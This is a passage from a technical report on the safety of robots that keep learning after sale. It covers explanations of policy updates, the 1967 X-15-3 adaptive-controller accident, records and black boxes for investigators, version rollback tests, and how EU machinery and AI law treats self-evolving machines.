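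The explanation should also identify the data that caused a change in behavior. If the arm now grips mugs more tightly, the cause might be ten dropped mugs on Tuesday or one faulty force sensor. Engineers can retrain without Tuesday's data and see whether the change disappears. They would have to repeat this several times, because two training runs on the same data can produce different policies by chance. In Sridharan's system, a new rule comes with the unexpected result that prompted it, which makes the cause much easier to find.

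Storing changes separately can also help. The Munich robot keeps each new skill in its own adapter and selects the one it needs for a task. Engineers could compare the robot's behaviour with and without an adapter. This would show what the adapter does, though not which of its training examples caused a particular movement.

Operators then need to know which situations are affected, in terms they can use. Most could do nothing with an accurate statement like "weight 1 rose by 0.3", but "the hand moves faster when it is more than 20 cm from the shelf" lets them decide where to stand. A counterfactual search could help find the boundary of the affected situations by looking for the smallest change to a situation that makes the old and new versions act differently. Gjærum and colleagues' method explains one fixed network at a time, so it would need to be adapted to compare two.

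Finally, every explanation must identify the version it describes. A tree built from the small network before its update was accurate then, but it would still predict 0.8 m/s at a distance of 1 m, which is dangerously wrong now that the arm moves at 1.04 m/s. Attribution maps, labels for internal patterns and written summaries go out of date in the same way. After an accident, investigators would need the records discussed in the next section to match an explanation to the version that was running.

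Explanations also take time to read. An operator might review one summary each morning, but not one for every update to a robot arm that learns while it works. Engineers could summarise a whole shift, but by then the robot would already have acted on each update. Explanations of these updates can therefore support a later investigation or a rollback, but only automatic limits can prevent harm in time.

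Researchers have tested parts of this on simulated vessels, video games, driving images and a table of coloured cubes. None of the experiments described here gave operators an explanation of a physical robot's update and measured whether they made the right decision about it. Such a study could show people the versions before and after each update, with faults planted in some of the updates, and ask them to approve or reject each one. A control group would see only test results. If the people given explanations rejected more of the faulty updates but no more of the good ones, that would be direct evidence that explaining updates makes a learning robot safer.

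## Accidents, field use and the records investigators need

Accident investigations can reveal combinations of faults that no tester thought to try. They can also show whether a controller that changes itself contributed to the harm, if someone recorded the changes. In one well-documented case, a research aircraft lost in 1967 had a controller that adjusted itself in flight by a fixed rule. The controller had no neural network and did not learn a policy from data, so the accident is direct evidence about adaptive control but only an analogy for robots that learn.

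### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (13.7 km), and it could climb to the edge of space. Only the third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell.

The MH-96 compared the rotation rate the pilot wanted with the actual rate and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. This proportion is called the gain. Suppose the pilot asks for a roll of 10 degrees per second and the aircraft is rolling at 6. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the surfaces by 0.5 × 4 = 2 degrees. In dense air this may be plenty, but in thin air it has almost no effect, so no single gain suits the whole flight.

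As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstruct the rule with the quantity

y = |G(δ)| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that picks out oscillations at the frequency where instability was likely, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative.

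The controller on X-15-3 worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the other two X-15s, and engineers could design the controller without accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. However, NASA found that stray signals could reduce the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose above the critical value and made the aircraft's motions grow.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight. One wingtip carried a new experiment, a moving probe for measuring the shock wave. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown on an X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, and its designers did not know that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage part that would arc in thin air. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events:

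- 10:31:07, one minute after release: the motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.
- 10:31:28: Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments.
- 10:31:40: he began a planned manoeuvre of rocking the wings, banked further than intended and started to drift slowly to the right.
- 10:32:28: he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft.
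- 10:33:05: near the top of the flight, he switched to a separate stick that controlled the aircraft's small rockets directly.
- 10:33:25: ground control told him that he was in good shape.
- 10:34:01: he reported a spin.
- 10:34:30: the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- 10:34:37: the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.
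- 10:34:54: the aircraft began to break up.

Adams was killed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. People already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams should have switched it off when he changed sticks, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. His workload was extremely heavy, and the evidence suggests that he responded to the rarely used mode of his two-mode attitude display as if it were the normal one.

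The most important failures were outside the controller. Managers had not required environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight. Ground control saw erratic data and knew about the warning lights. Alerting the pilot or ending the mission would very likely have made the flight recoverable, but ground control did neither. The adaptive controller made a dangerous dive fatal, but several other protections had already failed, so adaptation alone did not destroy X-15-3.

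The aircraft had survived 64 flights before this one. By the calculation for records without failures in the section on testing, that only puts a 95% upper limit of 4.6% on the chance of losing the aircraft on the next flight. The limit holds only if conditions are similar, and this was the first time the probe had operated at high altitude.

NASA also reported that pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, because of back-up channels, monitors and the adaptive gain. It listed this as a sign of reliability, but a controller that compensates for a fault can also hide it. A robot arm that learns to work around a loosening joint may keep shelving mugs at the usual rate until the joint gives way.

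### What later analysis found

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, paused there near the top of its climb, then entered a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillated. This resembles the real accident, except that the simulated wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from its spin, probably because the model did not include the pilot's recovery technique.

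They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounted for the limits of the control surfaces. If a controller commands a deflection of 40 degrees and the surface stops at 30, the aircraft responds less than expected, and a simple adaptive rule may react by commanding even more. The modern controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest. With the same simulated fault, it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-examines the accident using a controller of this type whose settings also vary with flight conditions.

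The 2008 paper's evidence does not support its claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation tested one assumed fault, of the kind the new controller was designed to handle, and left out the confusing display and the reassuring messages from the ground. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) instead emphasises how electrical, control and instrument failures together affected the pilot's decisions.

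The studies also drew on different records. Dydek and colleagues said that recorded flight data from the crash were unavailable, and relied on the radio transcript for the order of events. Orr and colleagues used reconstructed flight data. Barshi and colleagues plotted the MH-96's gains throughout the flight, which was possible because the X-15's instruments recorded them alongside speed, attitude and control positions. A robot that records its camera images but not its policy as it changes keeps less information about its controller than the X-15 did in the 1960s.

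As of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15.

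### Neural networks that learned on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned during flight and added corrections to the commands of a fixed control law. Engineers simulated failures, such as a jammed tail surface, and compared flights with and without learning. Limits set outside the networks capped the corrections, and the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's standard controller.

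After a simulated loss of stability, learning brought the aircraft's response closer to the intended one. But the networks kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so the engineers concluded that the method needed more work. This test is closer to on-robot learning than the MH-96 was, but it is still weak evidence about ordinary robots, because a test pilot who could disconnect the networks supervised all the learning, at an altitude that left time to recover.

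### Robots in commercial use

Nguyen and colleagues describe frozen policies as still the norm for humanoids, so field experience with learning robots is probably limited. Public accounts tend to report task performance rather than harm. Physical Intelligence, for example, reported how RECAP changed the rate of work and the share of failed tasks. By that measure, a robot that pinches someone's finger while folding a shirt might still be counted as successful, while a spoiled espresso counts as a failure even though nobody is hurt.

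Robots trained with RECAP run a fixed version until people install a retrained one. Field records can limit a version's failure rate more tightly when many robots share that version. If a maker retrains one policy centrally and sends it to 100 mug-lifting arms, they complete 24,000 episodes with it in a day. If none fails and the episodes are independent, the upper limit on that version's failure rate is about 0.012%. If each arm instead learns by itself overnight, each of the 100 versions gets only 240 episodes a day, and the limit after a day without failures is about 1.2%. However, a bad central update would reach all 100 arms the next morning.

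*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot accidents and a lawsuit over robot safety, but does not attribute any of these cases to learning after delivery. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control and damaged equipment during a test. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian when its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. In the lawsuit, a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoids could hit hard enough to fracture a skull, though the paper's account of the suit does not describe an injury. To call any of these cases a learning failure, an investigator would have to show that an update changed the robot's behaviour and that the earlier version would have acted differently.

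A lack of reported learning accidents would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 200 learning arms are at work and each has a 1% chance per year of injuring someone because of a bad update. If investigators always recognised the cause, the chance of a year without a report would be 13%. If they recognised it in only one case in ten, the chance would be 82%. They may well miss it, because a harmful update can look like a worn part, a careless operator or bad luck, and investigators cannot tell these apart without records of which software version each robot was running. The number of reports also means little unless someone publishes how many learning robots there are and how long they worked.

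### What an investigator must reconstruct

Suppose the mug-lifting arm closes its gripper on a helper's hand on a Thursday morning. It updated its policy overnight. The helper remembers that on Wednesday the arm stopped whenever a hand was in the crate. An investigator would need these records:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Camera images, joint positions and forces | Whether the hand was visible and how hard the gripper closed |
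| Action proposed by the policy and command sent to the motors | Whether the policy or another component chose the movement |
| Filter interventions, limits and current error bound | Whether the filter detected a danger, and from which measurements |
| Active version of the policy, memory and body model | What software was running at that moment |
| Update history, training data and approvals | What changed overnight, why, and who accepted it |
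| Repairs, calibration and fitted parts | Whether the body had changed too |

All these records need a common clock. If the camera's clock is 0.1 seconds behind the motors' clock and the robot's hand moves at 1 m/s, the hand's position in the two records will differ by 10 cm. Investigators could then get wrong whether the arm moved before or after the helper reached in.

With the images and both versions of the policy, the investigator can run Wednesday's version on the inputs the arm received on Thursday. If the old policy commands a stop where the new one closed the gripper, the update changed the decision. This comparison is straightforward only up to the first action that differs. After that, the old policy would have moved the arm elsewhere and the camera would have recorded different images, so the investigator needs a simulator or a careful trial with a dummy hand.

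Knowing which version was running does not prove that it caused the accident. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, make this distinction and point out that the surroundings and chance factors can change at the same time as the software. Perhaps the helper wore a dark glove for the first time on Thursday. If Wednesday's policy also fails to stop for the glove, the overnight update is not the explanation. An older update could still be the cause, so the investigator may have to test earlier versions until one stops for the glove.

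To find out why the policy changed, the investigator could retrain it without some of Wednesday's data. This requires the data, the starting weights, the training settings and the random seeds. Qin and colleagues audited their own robot software and found that such records were inadequate. The recorded seed did not control the noise or the placement of objects during training, and they had not kept two trained policies used in one experiment, so nobody could rerun those tests with the original weights. Their design called for logging the module version, the states before and after an action, its duration and any intervention, but the released software logged only the type and step of each intervention.

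### Recorders for robots

Aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators after a crash. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data, its actions and relevant information about its internal decisions.

Later designs try to record more of the reasoning between sensing and action. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a system that logs a robot's sensor data, commands and checks, along with the perception methods it used, their order and their intermediate results. Such a log could show, for example, that one method detected a glass and a later one rejected that detection. The paper hypothesizes that readable logs may increase trust.

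TRACE, a framework that Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, designed for warehouse robots, builds the record into the decision process. It works in four steps:

1. The perception layer identifies objects and records which sensor readings support each identification.
2. The belief layer records what the robot infers from them, such as a blocked aisle.
3. The action layer records the chosen action, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and what would have changed it.
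4. The execution layer compares the intended movement with the actual one and stores a timestamped record.

In one simulated example, the robot detected a worker 1.5 m away and stopped because it estimated a collision risk of 0.70. The record also showed that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 m away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. An investigator could trace the stop to a particular laser scan.

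Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decisions, or 50 seconds of operation at ten decisions per second. He reports that 98.6% of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor evidence and that 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. The second figure conflicts with his count of 23 incomplete records, which would leave 95.4%. The results also depend heavily on failure rates he chose for the simulation, such as a 2% chance of cutting off the recorded reason. He estimated the scores of competing explanation methods from their design and did not run them, so the comparison is not experimental evidence that TRACE works better.

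A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason. The measure does not test whether the logged reason is the real reason for the action. This may be a minor problem in TRACE's intended use, because the software chooses the action from explicit distances and risks. A vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements may have no list of alternatives to record, and if a separate program wrote one afterwards, the list could be wrong.

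For a learning robot, the most serious omission is that the listed record has no field for the policy's version or update history. The robot could run different networks on Wednesday and Thursday, and the records would have the same format and no sign of the change. A version number would be easy to add, but investigators could not examine that version unless its weights, training data and test results were also kept, which is more work. Temel also leaves tests on physical robots and studies with real investigators to future work.

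### Testing version control and rollback

Qin and colleagues treat each learned skill as a software module with its own version number. The component that selects skills stays fixed, so a change in the robot's software must come from one of the modules. They tested this arrangement on simulated robot arms and measured how well it kept out bad updates.

In the main test, two arms had to insert a peg into a hole. The software retrained the modules 13 times in each of four runs. Three times per run, the researchers secretly damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. They then compared three ways of handling updates:

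| Method | Result for 12 damaged versions | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | Average reward fell by 14.5% | Usually needed about one more round of training to recover |
| Test first, reject if reward is over 10% lower | Rejected all 12 | Also rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions |
| Accept, then roll back if reward falls by over 15% | Detected 9 | Missed all 3 in one run |

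The perfect score for testing first is less impressive because the researchers chose enough noise to push the damage well beyond the 10% limit. Measured losses ranged from 16% to 36%. The rejected undamaged versions were not necessarily good, because ordinary training can also make a policy worse. Their share ranged from none in two of the runs to half in another, so the average of 22.5% is a poor guide to the share on a different robot.

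Rollback had no false alarms, but it acts only after the robot has used the bad version. In a simulator this lowers reward. On the mug-lifting arm, a crushed hand could be the evidence that triggers the rollback. The missed cases had losses of 6% to 13.4% by the detector's own measure, which were within the tolerance. In a further test, the detector flagged none of the milder damage.

The detector could also miss a steady decline, because it compares each result with the median of the previous three. If every update reduced reward by 7%, each result would be only 13.5% below that median, which is too small a drop to trigger the detector. After ten updates, the robot would have lost more than half its original performance. The test before release has the same weakness. As with limits on the size of updates, the remedy is to also compare each candidate with a fixed reference version.

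The study also shows that a low violation count in a safety log can be misleading. Its action filter removed 98% to 100% of violations on five single-arm tasks, but largely by cancelling the robot's commands. An 8 cm margin had enlarged a small forbidden zone into a 26 cm square in the middle of the workspace. The filter discarded between 75% and 100% of all actions, and no task succeeded while it was on. Without the filter, only one of the six tasks had any success, in one of 50 episodes, so the zero success rates are weak evidence of the problem by themselves, and the discarded actions are much clearer evidence.

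In another version of the software, a programming error gave the filter a fixed point inside the forbidden zone instead of the hand's real position, so the filter blocked everything. An investigator who saw only the number of violations would have thought the record excellent in both cases. To detect such faults, the log must include the measurements that the filter received and whether the robot completed its task. On the two-armed task, the filter monitored only the first arm and removed only 35% of violations. A log from that arm alone would not have shown this.

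The researchers also found that their documentation described the modules incorrectly. It listed them as separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, but the software had trained each one on the whole task and switched between them on a timer. In the main configuration, the software never used the planner that was supposed to select them. In a separate comparison with equal training, a single policy still held the goal position at the end of 73% of the runs that reached it, compared with 2% for the rotating modules. An investigator who trusted the label "grasping module" would have looked in the wrong place for the cause of a dropped object.

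### Storage, bandwidth and privacy

Temel estimates that TRACE would produce 2–5 kilobytes per decision, or 1.7–4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. Over six months, 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes). He expects compression to reduce this to 2–5 petabytes but has not tested it at scale. His plan keeps full detail for 24 hours, then reduces unflagged decisions to summaries. This could suit a robot with a frozen policy, but when a robot keeps learning, the harmful effect of an update may appear weeks later, after the detailed records of the experience behind that update are gone.

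The estimate covers records of decisions, but replaying a policy also requires its camera images. One colour camera recording ten 640-by-480-pixel images per second produces 265 gigabytes of uncompressed data in an eight-hour shift. Sending this over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes almost six hours. Compressing the images fifty-fold cuts the transfer to about seven minutes, but the policy may choose a different action when an investigator feeds it the compressed images. A recorder could keep the original images for the seconds around each stop, impact or filter intervention and compressed ones for the rest, but it would lose detail about any harm that did not trigger an alarm.

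Storing every version of a small network is easy if it updates nightly. A policy with one million weights takes up 4 megabytes, so a year of nightly versions takes up 1.5 gigabytes. If the policy updates every second, it produces 115 gigabytes in one shift. Small adapters like those in SLowRL would reduce this greatly, because the recorder could store the original network once and then only the adapters. Engineers could also store the starting weights and training data and recompute any version later, but this works only if they can repeat the calculation exactly.

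Images needed to explain an accident may also show workers, customers or the inside of someone's home. Feng and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable for robots to store all their experience, and list the privacy of stored interactions as an unsolved problem. Deleting images of a person protects that person but may also remove data needed to explain an update. Owners could reduce this conflict by keeping most recordings on the robot, encrypting them and releasing them only after an incident. The robot would then need protected storage, because an impact or a later update could destroy the only copy.

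## Safety standards and law for machines that change after sale

Product safety law focuses on the moment of sale. A manufacturer examines a finished design, declares that it meets the rules and sells copies of it. If the copies are robots that learn, they may soon differ from that design and from each other.

### How certification usually works

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a manufacturer assessing a machine's risks must define how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it. The manufacturer must then identify the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. It should design hazards out where possible, then add guards or other protection, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain.

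One hazard of the mug-lifting arm is that its hand may strike a helper. A weaker motor would reduce the danger at its source. If the arm needs the stronger motor, the manufacturer can add a speed limiter that slows the hand when someone is near. The helper's safety then depends on the limiter, so the manufacturer must also decide how reliable the limiter needs to be.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, sets four levels of reliability for safety functions. For a function in continuous use, level 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Confirming this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one device. Engineers therefore use data on the hardware's components to calculate how often it will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so they follow a strict process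 of specification, design, review and testing to prevent errors in it.

A neural network fits this process badly. Engineers can specify what it should do, but they do not derive its weights from the specification, and no reviewer can check the weights one by one. If the network also learns after sale, the assessor's report is out of date after the first update.

Anyone who makes a major change to a machine after sale normally has to repeat the safety assessment. This is practical when changes are rare and a person decides on each one, but not for a robot arm that updates itself every night.

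### When the EU Machinery Regulation applies

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, give 14 January, which was the date until an official correction changed it. The regulation's duties apply when a machine is sold, so a robot arm sold in December 2026 does not have to meet them merely because it is still learning in 2030.

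The introduction to the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) describes machines that work on defined tasks but can learn new actions, and notes that earlier law had gaps in dealing with them. However, the regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it would not govern most of the hardware experiments described earlier. It also excludes cars, aircraft, military machines and many household appliances.

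Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. For six categories, a notified body must take part, which is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Two of the six concern learning:

- safety components, sold separately, that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour
- machines with built-in systems of this kind that perform safety functions

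According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the assessor of a machine in the second category examines only the built-in safety system. On the mug-lifting arm, the assessor would examine a learned speed limiter but not the learned grasping policy.

The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every copy matches it. Robot arms that leave the factory with identical limiters will stop matching if each limiter learns separately. A type certificate lasts up to five years, and a limiter that updates nightly would go through 1,825 versions in that time. Unit verification examines a single machine and becomes outdated just as quickly. Full quality assurance looks more suitable because the notified body approves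 the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. That system could include the update procedure, although the regulation does not explain how to assess one.

### Duties for self-evolving machines

Annex III of the European Union's regulation contains the safety requirements. Several apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour even if no notified body takes part.

The manufacturer has to include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, as part of the machine's intended evolution. If a robot arm can learn new grasps, the manufacturer should consider what happens when the arm lifts two mugs at once or squeezes harder. It is less clear how this requirement applies to unintended side effects of learning, such as an arm forgetting how to release a trapped hand. But researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for decades, so a manufacturer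 could hardly call it unforeseeable.

The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Engineers can enforce the movement space with fixed limits on position, but a task has no clear boundary. A manufacturer could define the task broadly, for example as "moving objects". A robot arm could then learn to pick up knives without leaving its task, but the risk assessment would have to cover knives.

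Another requirement forbids the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and it explicitly covers the learning phase. A strict reading could rule out nearly all learning by a neural network, because almost any change to the weights might have a dangerous effect in some situation. A more workable reading is that learning must not weaken the components that keep the machine safe. The obvious way to comply would then be a fixed safety filter outside the policy.

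The regulation requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times, but it does not specify how. Rolling back to an earlier version may not be enough if the machine has physically changed since then. If the robot keeps learning from the same data, it may also relearn the behaviour that someone has just corrected.

For software-based safety systems, the machine must record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years from the upload. The word "uploaded" fits a manufacturer's release better than weights the robot has calculated itself. Both records are only for a national authority to check compliance, so an injured helper cannot use these rules to obtain them.

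These logs would contain much less than an investigator of the gripper accident would need, because they would cover the limiter's decisions but not necessarily those of the grasping policy. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration. That rule might cover an overnight update to the grasping policy, but its text does not mention learned weights.

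Authorities may also request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something people can understand. This definition covers the code that runs a neural network but not the network's weights, which determine the robot's behaviour.

The closest thing to a duty to explain is a requirement that self-evolving machines, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, such as "what it is going to do and why". The rule does not require the explanation to be faithful. Because it covers only planned actions, it also does not clearly oblige a manufacturer to tell operators what a recent update changed.

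Under the same part of Annex III, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to justify a design whose safety depends on an operator watching the arm all day as it learns.

### When learning counts as a substantial modification

A change after sale counts as a substantial modification under the European Union's regulation only if it meets all these conditions:

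- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

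A dangerous learned update can escape reassessment if the manufacturer planned for that kind of learning. Suppose the owner of a mug-lifting arm fits much longer fingers that the manufacturer never planned for, and then needs a new light barrier connected to the arm's safety controls. This is a substantial modification, so the owner legally becomes the manufacturer. If the arm instead learns overnight to move dangerously, the change may not count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned for the arm to learn.

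In that case, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not meet the requirements must still correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if people are at risk. An authority can also order a recall of a machine that meets every requirement but is dangerous anyway. These powers work only if someone notices the danger, which may not happen until after an injury.

It is also unclear who is responsible when a robot makes an unforeseen change to itself that meets all the conditions. The duties fall on the person or company that carries out the modification, but the owner supplied the data and the manufacturer wrote the update procedure, so each could blame the other.

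### Whether "self-evolving" includes frozen models

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025) argues that the term includes networks whose training ended before sale, because the main danger is that trained behaviour is hard to predict, even after training stops. Intertek sells testing, certification and compliance services and would gain from a wide interpretation. This is a reason for caution but does not refute the argument.

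The wording mostly favours the narrower interpretation, because something "self-evolving" can normally change by itself, and a frozen network can't. The risk assessment rule also refers to evolution during the machine's lifecycle, and the introduction to the signed text refers to machines that can learn new actions. But the wide interpretation fits one of the regulation's purposes better. One reason for requiring a notified body is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and frozen networks can create that uncertainty too.

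How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how the manufacturer sells the network. Suppose a frozen network slows the arm when it detects people. If the network is built into the arm, the wide interpretation requires assessment by a notified body, while the narrow one probably lets the manufacturer do the assessment.

A detector sold separately may need assessment by a notified body under either interpretation. Devices that detect people are on another list, and manufacturers may assess products on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has officially listed as a way to comply. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) from April describe the same condition and show that the Commission had not yet adopted its first decision listing standards under the new regulation.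 In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standards under the regulation dealt with AI yet.

Official guidance may narrow the dispute. IBF Solutions' page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide, reported in November 2026 that the expert group had approved four chapters. The draft on AI-supported safety functions was not among them because the editorial group had not fully approved it. The finished guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still decide differently.

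### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. AI in a machine can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" also affects this classification. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May, which clarify existing duties without adding new ones (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026).

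Two months later, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed how these duties apply to machinery. Since 27 July 2026, only a few parts of the AI Act have applied to machinery directly, including the classification rule and a rule on testing in real conditions. The Commission must add the other relevant requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

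Supporters of the change want to avoid overlapping rules. Without it, a manufacturer might have had to assess a robot arm's learned speed limiter under the AI Act and the whole arm under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, expects that one assessment will now normally be enough. Machinery specialists can also adapt general requirements to physical hazards, for example by defining human oversight in terms of stopping distance and access to an emergency stop.

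Others may doubt that there was much duplication to remove. The same Digital Omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with problems such as unpredictable model behaviour and lack of transparency. The change also replaces requirements that lawmakers had already written with ones the Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the new requirements contain. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text but cannot amend it.

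In principle, the transfer leaves no gap, because the AI Act's own duties for high-risk products also start on 2 August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, however, the AI Act will no longer apply to machines as a fallback. Until then, machines must meet the existing Annex III, including its rules on learning. The notified bodies will also have to revise their guidance, since one sheet from 2025 still calls for checking learned safety systems directly against the AI Act.

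### A new grasp and a speed limiter

Suppose a manufacturer designs the mug-lifting arm to learn new grasps overnight and sells it in the EU after January 2027. A software speed limiter keeps the hand at or below 0.25 m/s whenever someone is within reach. The manufacturer's duties depend on whether the limiter also learns.

| Duty | Grasp learns, limiter stays fixed | Limiter also learns |
|---|---|---|
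| Assessment by a notified body | Not required for the grasping policy | Required for the limiter |
| Risk assessment before sale | Covers grasps the arm may foreseeably learn | Also covers how the limiter may change |
| Task and movement space | Arm must stay inside | Arm must stay inside |
| Record of safety decisions | Kept for one year | Kept for one year |
| Correction by people | Possible at all times | Possible at all times, including for the limiter |
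| AI requirements due by August 2028 | Probably do not apply | Apply |

If the limiter is fixed, the manufacturer can let the grasping policy change without having the limiter reassessed each time, as long as the limiter's assumptions still hold. If the certificate assumes a load of up to 1 kg and the arm learns to carry three 0.4 kg mugs at once, the arm may need more distance to stop than the assessor allowed for. The manufacturer should limit the load as well as the speed.

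The new grasp can also cause harm at a permitted speed. The arm might learn to hold mugs by the rim, which saves time but lets some slip. Annex III requires designers to pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping what it holds, and a speed limiter does not prevent drops. The manufacturer would have to test the grasp or prevent the arm from using it near people.

If the limiter learns, it might start to permit 0.4 m/s when it predicts that the helper is about to step back. An incorrect prediction could injure someone, so the rule against hazardous changes to settings should prevent this update. The manufacturer could add a fixed maximum of 0.25 m/s near people and let the learned part choose only lower speeds. It might then argue that the fixed maximum alone performs the safety function and that the learned part needs no assessment by a notified body. This would be reasonable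 if a sensor that doesn't learn also detected when someone was near, but if the learned part did the detecting, people's safety would still depend on learning.

### Standards for robots, aircraft and medical devices

Most technical standards also assume that safety functions stay fixed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and against software that reconfigures itself during operation, at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that functional safety engineers can assess with existing standards from AI that needs additional methods. It also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises the AI. Manufacturers cannot certify a product against it, because a technical report offers guidance rather than requirements.

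ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping and speed monitoring. If an arm learns new grasps, its manufacturer can apply the standard by keeping these functions separate from the learned policy. The standard does not provide a way to approve a stream of learned updates to the safety functions.

Robots that help people directly have a different standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and includes hazards from wrong autonomous decisions. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a two-legged humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto someone. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. Until such standards exist, manufacturers have to justify more of their designs from first principles, and they have even more to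 justify if the robot learns.

European aviation guidance is the most cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, but not systems that learn in operation. The Digital Omnibus applies the AI Act's requirements to aviation somewhat more loosely than to machinery, since future aviation rules must take them into account, while the machinery rules must ensure that they are reflected.

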